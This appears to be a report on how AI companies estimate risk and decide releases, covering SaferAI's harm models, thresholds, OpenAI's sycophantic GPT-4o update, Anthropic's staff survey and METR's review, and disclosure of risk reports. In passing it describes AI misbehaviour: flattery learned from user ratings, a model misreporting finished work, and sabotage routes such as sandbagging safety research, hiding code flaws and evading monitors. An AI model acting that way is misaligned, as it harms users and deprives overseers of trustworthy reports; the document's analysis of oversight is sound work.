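The range an expert gives can matter as much as her best guess. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a curve whose average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the ends of the curve and m is the most likely value. If the most likely damage is $2 million and the curve runs from $1 million to $9 million, the average is (1 + 8 + 9) / 6 = $3 million. An expert who sets a high upper end can therefore raise the estimated harm by half without changing her best guess.

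With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that these experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average without justification, so at least part of the fall seems to be an artefact. When the researchers assumed an AI that could solve every task they had taken from the two tests, estimated harm rose further. AI models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so this second case is probably closer to today's models. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios. SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

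The method produces a range as well as an average, and someone has to choose what to show an executive. In the human experts' results for ransomware, a few very high outcomes pulled the average up so far that more than three quarters of the simulations fell below it. An executive who saw only the median would miss those outcomes. The range describes uncertainty about the average year, so a single disastrous attack could cost far more than the top of the range.

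The safety team would notice that the study also leaves out the effect of filters and access limits, although much of a company's debate before a launch is about them. The study assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, because determined people can often get around safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, and whoever estimated that chance would have a lot of influence.

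### An estimate that decides a release

An invented example shows how much can depend on one number. Ten criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. Expected harm is 10 × 5 × 0.04 × $2 million = $4 million a year. A company wants to release an AI model that would let each group make 8 attempts a year. Its policy is not to release any model that adds more than $5 million a year in expected harm. Everyone accepts these figures, but two experts disagree about the success rate with the new model.

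| Case | Attempts per group | Success rate | Expected harm per year | Added harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 5 | 4% | $4.0 million | – | – |
| With it, first expert | 8 | 4.5% | $7.2 million | $3.2 million | Yes |
| With it, exactly at the limit | 8 | 5.625% | $9.0 million | $5.0 million | Just |
| With it, second expert | 8 | 6% | $9.6 million | $5.6 million | No |

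The experts' estimates differ by only 1.5 percentage points, a small disagreement on a question like this, but it is enough to determine whether the company can release the model.

Asking more experts helps, but the result then depends on who they are. Suppose the company averages the answers of nine experts, each of whom agrees with one of these two. The release fails only if at least seven of the nine choose 6%. A manager who chooses which experts to invite could therefore affect the outcome without changing the calculation.

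The safeguards team could also reverse the result. If its filters kept five of the ten groups from using the model, those five would still cause $2 million of harm a year without it. The other five would cause $4.8 million, even using the second expert's figure. The added harm would be $2.8 million, and the model would pass easily.

The company also needs a rule for dealing with disagreement between experts. If it gives the two experts equal weight, the average success rate is 5.25% and the added harm is $4.4 million, which is within the limit. But on the same evidence, there is a 50% chance that the release will break the limit. The company would go ahead if its rule used the average, but not if it had to be 90% sure of staying within the limit. No one can decide which rule is right from knowledge of ransomware alone.

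### Who sets the limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of limit. A compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, works best as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to risk than computation and easier to assess than risk itself. The third kind is a risk threshold, such as the $5 million limit in the example.

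A company can use a risk threshold directly, by comparing it with a risk estimate before each release, or indirectly, to set its capability thresholds. In the example, the company would work backwards from $5 million to a success rate of 5.625%. It would then ask experts which test task an AI would have to solve before attackers could reach that rate. That task becomes the capability threshold, and testers then only need to check whether a new model can solve it.

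When a company uses a risk model indirectly, to set a threshold in advance, experts argue about the numbers before anyone knows which launch is at stake. A product manager with a launch date therefore has less reason to pressure the experts. But a director who doubts the threshold a year later would find it hard to reopen the argument, because the company has stopped discussing the calculation behind it.

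Someone must also decide whether the limit applies to total harm or to added harm. If the $5 million limit applied to total harm, the AI model would fail on both experts' estimates. If it applied to added harm, and a competitor had already released a model that brought harm up to $7.2 million, the new model would pass because it would add only $2.4 million even on the second expert's figure. Three releases in a row that each added $2.4 million would each stay within that limit, but together they would raise the yearly harm by $7.2 million.

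Jackson and colleagues object to using marginal risk. They argue that when companies compare new models only with existing AI, intolerable risks can gradually come to seem normal. The argument for using it is that holding back a model achieves little if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Both points are correct, and a company could report the risk both with and without that comparison.

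Once the company has chosen a measure, it must still decide how much risk to accept, which is a value judgement that can't be settled by risk modelling. Two people can agree that a release would add $5.6 million of harm a year and disagree about whether to go ahead. One may think that better medical research is worth the harm, while the other may object that the victims never agreed to bear it. Modellers can tell them what a lower limit would mean giving up, or how the risk compares with others that society tolerates.

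Jackson and colleagues write that defining intolerable risk "remains a societal, not statistical, challenge". They point out that people don't choose to be exposed to AI-enabled attacks, that the companies and governments in control are separate from the people affected, and that public opinion can take a long time to change safety standards. In aviation, a public regulator sets the standard. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. No public body has set an equivalent for AI. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't set a limit on how probable one can be.

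### A network that ends in a threshold

SaferAI estimates the damage from one type of attack at a time and leaves others to compare it with a limit. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley also use Bayesian networks, but they propose making the threshold the network's final node, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Test results, attackers' behaviour, defences and the form of release all feed into that node. They illustrate the approach with phishing and don't propose a definitive threshold.

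Such a network can update its probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model can write phishing messages as well as a professional. A test gives a positive result for 90% of models that can and 30% of models that can't. After a positive result, the probability rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. The network carries this change through to the final node. An analyst can also assume an "intolerable" outcome and work backwards to find the combination of causes most likely to have produced it.

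Experts have more influence in this approach when data are scarce. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations, with a larger set for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert estimates a success rate of 6%, and real records later show 1 success in 50 attempts. If her estimate counts as 50 imaginary attempts, the combined rate is 4 out of 100, or 4%. If it counts as 450, the combined rate is 28 out of 500, or 5.6%, which is close to her original estimate. Weighting experts by their confidence calls for care, because some of SaferAI's experts stayed confident even when they disagreed with everyone else.

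A network of this kind could make release decisions more consistent, but it shifts the value judgement to whoever defines where "high" ends and "intolerable" begins. An executive who sees only the word "high" on a screen may not realise that anyone made that choice.

### How companies use risk estimates now

Companies still rely mostly on capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observed that risk thresholds were not commonly used for AI. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found that companies' thresholds for cyber risk generally included no probabilities.

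Some companies use numbers in their thresholds. Magic, which builds AI for programming, refers to a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of cyberattackers. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. These numbers all describe what a model can do, and none sets a limit on the probability of harm.

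OpenAI comes closest to using a risk model, with its unpublished estimates of probability and severity. But its Safety Advisory Group still relies on holistic judgement, so the estimates may influence its discussions a lot or very little.

Anthropic's approval rule for Risk Reports depends on the phrase "major role", which the policy doesn't define with a number. The company's biology trial with Claude Opus 4 produced a measurement that a risk model could use. But Anthropic didn't publish the other inputs, such as how many people might try to make a biological weapon or how much harm might result.

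Companies can reasonably use judgement while the estimates are this rough, and SaferAI gives the same advice about its own figures. But unless a company states a limit, a board member can't object to a release by pointing out that it would exceed that limit. She has to argue that the executives' judgement is wrong, which is harder because she sees less of the evidence than they do.

Regulation may push companies to quantify risk more. The European Union's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to model and estimate the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code doesn't define that term, and experts don't agree on which methods qualify. For now, whoever writes a company's risk assessment has much freedom to choose a method.

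### Missing scenarios, false precision and validation

The workshop paper contains the fullest set of objections to these methods. Several of its authors helped develop SaferAI's approach or the Berkeley one, which means much of the criticism comes from people who want risk modelling to succeed.

Some workshop participants worried that nobody can list all the ways an AI model might cause harm. An estimate based on nine types of attack leaves out every other type, so it is probably a lower bound on the total. A partial risk model can give a good reason to stop a release but only a weak reason to approve one. In the invented example, if ransomware alone adds $5.6 million, the company already knows that the release would exceed its $5 million limit. If ransomware adds $3.2 million, the company can't conclude that the release is acceptable, because other attacks might add the remaining $1.8 million.

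Jackson and colleagues reply that people should match the risk model to the question. An incomplete model may still show which safeguard would prevent the most harm, but a company that wants to show its risk is below a limit needs cautious assumptions and an upper estimate. There is still no agreement on how many scenarios are enough, even for cyberattacks, which are much better documented than loss of control over AI.

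Adding detail to cover more possibilities can create false precision. Ten factors have 45 possible pairs, and any pair might be related, but most current risk models treat the factors as independent. That can produce a large error. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, AI helps attackers only a little, so 5 groups attack and 2% of their attempts succeed. In the other, it helps a lot, so 50 groups attack and 10% succeed. If each group makes one attempt, the expected number of successes is (0.1 + 5) / 2 = 2.55. An analyst who averages the two factors separately gets 27.5 groups and a 6% success rate, which gives only 1.65. SaferAI acknowledges that its method doesn't capture this link between the success rate and the number of attackers.

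The workshop participants favoured several simple risk models with different assumptions over one very elaborate model. If two models give different estimates of the damage in dollars but identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, a company can still act on that shared result. SaferAI argues for exact numbers because they let experts pinpoint where they disagree. That is a good reason to use numbers in a discussion, but a much weaker reason to base decisions on them alone.

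The most serious objection to these estimates is that nobody has shown they are accurate. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that worry AI researchers haven't happened, and the purpose of the estimates is to help prevent them. Agreement between human and simulated experts doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since both could be wrong.

Researchers can at least test parts of a risk model. They can compare an expert's estimate for one step of an attack with the results of a trial in which some people have AI and others don't. SaferAI wants to record its predictions before such trials begin. Researchers can also vary each input to see how much the conclusion changes. If it hardly changes, an error in that input matters less. Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model has to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not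 predict the future perfectly. It should be compared with the unaided judgement that companies use now, which nobody has validated either.

SaferAI has also made a testable prediction. One of its risk models implies that when AI can solve all of BountyBench, criminal groups will carry out many more attacks in which they lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security analysts to notice, but it would be hard to prove that AI caused it because attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. Security companies and large firms that face many attacks, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are best placed to check the prediction. Those three also develop AI models, so some of the evidence on the accuracy of the risk estimates belongs to companies whose releases the estimates might one day restrict.

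## What happens when measurements and judgement disagree

A company's test scores can conflict with the judgement of people who have used the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had good test results, even though some of the company's expert testers were uneasy about it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold, but most of the staff it asked thought the model hadn't.

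### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied affirmations that celebrated hunger.

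In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Software developer Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer one that followed on 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

That longer explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the fault arose. During part of the training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and the model learns to write higher-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

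OpenAI checked the update in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, tested personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. Experienced model designers also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

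Offline results generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, testers had been told to focus on these, which may explain why they described the problem that way.

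OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the launch process did not use that research. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update because users had responded well, and it later described that decision as "the wrong call".

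By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### Why the scores prevailed

OpenAI hasn't disclosed who made the decision, how many testers had doubts, or whether any of them asked for a delay. The testers' doubts understandably had little influence, because a tester who feels that something is off can't say how far off it is, or how far off it would have to be to justify stopping a launch. Leaders also can't cancel every update that somebody dislikes, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year.

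The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, though. OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings to judge it, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on the test because of its flattery. A rating also records how someone feels about one answer, while the harm from flattery may build up over weeks of conversation. The designers' doubts didn't depend on those ratings, so they deserved more weight than they would get from simply counting testers and users.

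OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules. It promised to treat deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them well and the A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

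Of these changes, the new grounds for blocking a launch help testers most, because their objections can now count without a number to support them. The rule doesn't specify how many testers must object or who decides whether an objection is serious enough. OpenAI later cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly over how honestly the model reported finished work. This is consistent with the rule but doesn't show that the rule caused the cancellation.

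The new sycophancy tests will help with a fault OpenAI already knows about, but the next unfamiliar fault will probably also be noticed first as somebody's vague impression, before anyone has built a test for it.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic's policy in force in February 2026 set a threshold for AI that does AI research, which a model crossed if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The fear is that such a model could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk would no longer work.

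Anthropic had tried to rule this out with tests made up of short research tasks. A model that fails most of these tasks can't do the whole job, but one that solves them all might still be unable to run a project for several weeks, so only a low score is conclusive. Once models pass nearly every task, the tests are saturated and no longer help to rule anything out.

Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, had scored 0.604 on one set of tasks, above Anthropic's limit of 0.6. Opus 4.6 also exceeded the limits on most of the other tasks. One task was to speed up a piece of code, and the limit was 300 times the original speed, which Anthropic treated as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with experimental supporting software.

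Anthropic therefore based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The survey asked whether improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that helps a model carry out long tasks) were more than 50% likely to make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

Of the 16 respondents, 11 answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, for example by doubting that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. After these conversations, Anthropic concluded that the five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the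 model's abilities on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

Anthropic had surveyed staff about Opus 4.5 as well, but in a different way.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 18 | 16 |
| How Anthropic chose them | Mostly from the 30 members of staff who used Claude Code, its programming tool, the most | A wider mix, including infrastructure and maintenance staff |
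| Preparation | More than two hours of deliberate testing, with notes and transcripts | Not described |
| Rule for ruling out the threshold | Under half think the model can fully automate a junior researcher, and the median productivity boost is below 3× | None set in advance |
| Answers on replacing a researcher | None thought it crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible; reported as none after follow-up |
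| Estimated productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

Survey results depend on who is asked. Heavy users know the model best, but they may use it so much because their work is unusually easy to automate. A wider group represents the company better but includes people with less experience of the model. Anthropic acknowledged both problems. The average productivity estimate fell even though the model was newer, and Anthropic noted that its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users.

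Opus 4.6 would have passed Anthropic's earlier rule on the first answers. The five dissenting answers were 31% of the 16, below the rule's threshold of half, and the median gain of 100% was a doubling, short of the 3× threshold. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Anthropic could have kept the rule, counted the five dissenting answers, and still defended its conclusion.

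The survey result made little difference to what Anthropic had to do. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the company would have needed a level of security it already had and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. It had already promised to write that argument for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, partly to avoid relying on difficult judgements like this one. It published the document on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

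Anthropic admitted that its case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and it expected models to cross it in the near future. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that the company had chosen the right level of safeguards but that its system for choosing had broken down.

### METR's criticisms

Anthropic made the same argument about automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report, and METR reviewed that part of the report. METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 8 May, one assessing the report as it stood and one allowing for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, and it removed nothing from the review.

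The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects most strongly to the answer options. The most reassuring one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have received 16 reassuring answers, but nobody would call a 40% chance very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people write any percentage.

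The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The title named the threshold, and the first line stated that staff answers were one of the main inputs for ruling it in or out. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both the wording and the small sample minor problems.

METR was also concerned that Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. People may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, checking only the answers that implied more risk can distort the result. If a quarter of all respondents misread the question, that would include nearly three of the 11 who answered "unlikely",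 and Anthropic did not follow up with them.

One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic counted this person as a no, explaining to METR that the person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR treated this as a significant issue and suggested it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer. METR left the criticism out of its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it advises people to read the original review.

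Better survey design would not answer all of METR's objections. Its controlled trials have made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It also argued that a model could be dangerous without replacing anyone. If AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, progress might still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own testing and by months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. The executives who approved the launch couldn't have had those months of evidence, so they relied more on the survey than METR later had to.

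### From opinions back to a number

Anthropic has since changed the threshold. By July 2026 it covered either a model that could substitute for the company's researchers and engineers or a dramatic acceleration of research due to AI. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 met neither condition. The second condition covers the danger METR had described, in which research speeds up while people stay in charge.

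In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). It kept its rating of the risk at "low". According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic seemed noticeably less confident in that rating because the best tests had saturated.

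The company used the same two conditions in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, states that the model is well below the company's researchers in ability and that its effect on the speed of research is in line with current trends. METR's testing was consistent with this. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the more specific reason that the company's internal measures didn't show a sustained 2× acceleration due to AI. Anthropic therefore still judges whether a model could replace its staff, but it can now compare that judgement with a measurement of speed and outside tests.

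When an estimate is close to a threshold, people can still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In November, Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9×, and possibly by as much as 3×. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi argued that Anthropic couldn't confidently deny a large acceleration after an estimate like that. METR's figure was for a different internal model, though he considers the two reasonably close. *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report from Denar.mk, pointed out that the estimate also had many uncertainties.

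If the limit is still 2×, the central estimate is just below it and the top of the range is far above it. As in the ransomware example, the result then depends on how sure the company has to be of staying within the limit, and a more precise definition of acceleration wouldn't settle that.

### Who gains influence when tests stop working

Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which leaders defer to staff only when they can't judge for themselves, helps to explain both cases. OpenAI's leaders thought they had learned enough from the A/B test to judge for themselves, so they went against the testers. They were wrong about how much they had learned. The theory leaves out this kind of mistake because the people in it know whether they are informed.

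When Anthropic's tests stopped being informative, its executives needed their staff's opinions again. The evaluators who had built the automated tests lost influence because their scores no longer determined decisions. Researchers and engineers who used the model in their daily work gained some influence. The people who wrote the survey and interpreted its results probably gained the most, because they were no longer constrained by a limit set in advance.

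Saturation also makes it harder to hold executives to a rule. Anyone can check whether a model scored below a published limit, but when 16 people give mixed answers and there is no rule for counting them, outsiders have to trust whoever did the counting. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the final determination on both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but they had more room for interpretation on Opus 4.6.

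In both cases, the company sided with the evidence that favoured a launch. OpenAI trusted its scores over its testers, and Anthropic trusted its staff when its tests no longer gave a clear answer. Two cases are too few to show a pattern, and METR's conclusion suggests that Anthropic's judgement was correct. Even so, a company could avoid the suspicion that it chooses convenient evidence by deciding, before the results arrive, what it will do if tests and people disagree. OpenAI has partly done this by promising to block launches on qualitative grounds.

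### Whether answering a survey counts as taking part

The 16 Anthropic staff supplied evidence, but they had much less opportunity to challenge it and no part in the release decision. The company selected them, wrote the question, limited the possible answers and summarised the result. It asked them about the model's ability, not whether releasing it was wise. An engineer who thought Opus 4.6 could double the pace of research without replacing anyone could not say so when answering the most important question.

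This was arguably still participation, because the staff's answers were the main basis for the determination, and most employees have less influence than that over a release. The five who disagreed had a chance to explain why. Anthropic published the first answers and some of the staff's complaints about the model, such as its lack of "taste", and METR could then use those answers to challenge the company's summary.

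One test of whether staff had a real say is whether their answers could have changed the result under a rule set beforehand. The Opus 4.5 survey passes that test, because nine yes answers out of 18 would have broken the rule. In the Opus 4.6 survey, no number of yes answers would have settled the matter, and Anthropic reopened the five it received. The people who gave those answers talked with the company, but they could not know whether any answer would have counted against it.

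Anthropic could fix much of this with little effort. With only 16 people, it could show each of them how it had counted their answer before publishing the total, and print any objections. That would probably have revealed that one person never gave a direct answer. Anthropic could also ask its Alignment Stress Testing team, which already reviews and criticises the evaluators' report, to write the question.

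The users in OpenAI's A/B test had even less influence. They rated answers, perhaps without knowing that a launch depended on their ratings, and they couldn't use a thumbs-up to say that an answer was pleasant to read but bad advice. Volunteers in the early testing that OpenAI promised could at least describe a problem in their own words.

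## Who can inspect and challenge a risk assessment

METR could criticise Anthropic's staff survey because it was able to read the questions and the first answers. Someone who knew only the conclusion, that the risk was very low, would have had nothing specific to dispute. The same goes for a quantitative risk model. A company can disclose four parts of it separately:

- Structure: which harms and causal steps it covers, and how the calculation combines them.
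- Parameter values: the numbers that go in, such as how many groups attack.
- Evidence: the test results, incident records and expert answers behind those numbers.
- Reasoning: why the result led the company to release the AI model, restrict it or wait.

Suppose the company in the invented ransomware example reports expected harm of $7.2 million a year and publishes everything except the number of attempts per group and the success rate. With ten groups and $2 million per success, outsiders can work out that attempts times success rate is 0.36. But 8 attempts at 4.5% and 6 attempts at 6% both give 0.36. An expert who expects 8 attempts at 6% would know that her total is higher than the company's, but not which of its numbers she disagrees with.

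If she also gets the values, she can dispute the 4.5%, and if she gets the evidence, she may find that it was one person's guess. People without technical training can most easily challenge the reasoning, for example by asking why the company relies on an average when there is an even chance of exceeding its limit.

### What goes into Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a Risk Report covers the threats that staff considered and how they chose them, the test results for each model, and the safeguards and how well they work. Staff then assess the risk that remains from each threat, rate the overall risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. They must also review whether decisions to use a model internally between reports still seem reasonable, which lets a critic compare an old judgement with what happened next.

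The reports are weakest on parameter values. The policy's list of their contents doesn't include a probability of harm, and Anthropic's published ratings have been phrases such as "very low but not negligible". When the company introduced the reports in February 2026, however, it said they "quantify risk across all our deployed models".

The table shows who sees each part, as far as Anthropic's rules and announcements make it clear.

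| Who | Structure | Parameter values | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experts who draft the report | All | All | All | Their own, though two executives make the decision |
| Other technical staff | Full report for at least 200 employees; minimal redactions for other staff with regular clearance | Any in their version | Their version's account, plus what they see at work | Their version's account |
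| The board and the Trust | Full report | Any in the report | The report's account and the internal criticism | The report and the executives' decision |
| Outside reviewers | Full report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons | Any in the report | The report's account and some answers to questions; METR's embedded team also sees internal systems | The report's account |
| The public | Most | Few | Selected results | The published account |

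The policy doesn't specify which 200 employees get the full report or who picks them, although Anthropic relies on them to object to excessive redactions.

Anthropic can redact material to obey the law, protect its intellectual property, protect the public or preserve someone's privacy. It promises to tell readers about each redaction in the public version and aims to give a short reason, so they at least know where material is missing.

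### The redactions in the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model might act on its own in ways that later lead to catastrophe. Its structure is largely public. Anthropic describes eight routes to harm, such as deliberately doing poor safety research or hiding flaws in code to help a future model. For each route, it estimates how often and how skilfully the model would have to misbehave, and rates the main protections as strong, moderate or weak.

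Anthropic removed text that it thought would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The company's internal Stress-Testing Team and its technical employees more broadly could read the removed text. Anthropic also planned to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to count as evidence about the new one. In a footnote to that argument, it says it redacted some content to protect intellectual property, so the public can't fully check the claim that the differences between the models are small. The missing text may be trivial, and Anthropic has other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, but readers of the public version can't tell how much the redaction matters.

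Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic describes checking whether any of its training tasks encouraged the model to seek power. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each set of tasks from 0 to 100. No score was above 18, although the grader failed to run on a small minority of the sets. Anthropic published the instructions and the highest score, but outsiders don't have the tasks or the code, so they can't repeat the exercise or judge whether 18 is reassuring.

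The report does make some later challenges easier, because Anthropic lists conditions that would call its argument into question for a new model. One is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing. Another is a risky use of the model in which fewer than 25 technical staff can meaningfully see what the model is doing. If an engineer knows that only ten people can see this, they can object on that specific point without disputing the whole assessment.

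### When outsiders have to review a report

Anthropic has to get an outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted, so the executives can't block that finding by themselves.

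However, Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold, and in November 2026 it still judged that its newest model had not. The rule is also narrow, since even a heavily redacted assessment of biological weapons wouldn't require a review unless the model had also crossed the research threshold. The Trust can request a review in such a case but doesn't have to.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. They must understand how tests can mislead, have reasons to be candid, and have no financial interest in the company. They assess the report's reasoning, say where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risk, and judge whether the redactions are fair. They can't publish secrets such as a model's architecture or size, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic treated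 them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the reports because no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way. But it objected that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The analysis covered the February version, which did not yet let the Trust request reviews. METR has since reviewed several Risk Reports, apparently without the rule requiring outside review ever applying. Anthropic therefore invites more outside review than its rules require, and it could stop without breaking them.

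### OpenAI's model reports and system cards

OpenAI records its assessment of a model and its safeguards in a model report, which California's law calls a transparency report. It also publishes details in a system card or similar document at launch. With GPT-6 Astra, the public saw much of the assessment's structure and evidence, but few of the parameter values and little of the reasoning.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't promise in its 2026 framework to disclose each redaction, so a reader may not know that something is missing. The framework doesn't require outside review either. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts to help assess a risk or judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

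OpenAI is more specific about when it will update an assessment. For models covered by EU law, it will update the model report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. Every six months it also considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip that update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Skipping the update saves work, but customers may keep using the older model long after its replacement is released.

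### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that isn't enough. A model may cause harm while only the company is using it, the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo points out that the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. This is a good example, though Apollo has a stake in the argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator.

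An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

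Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

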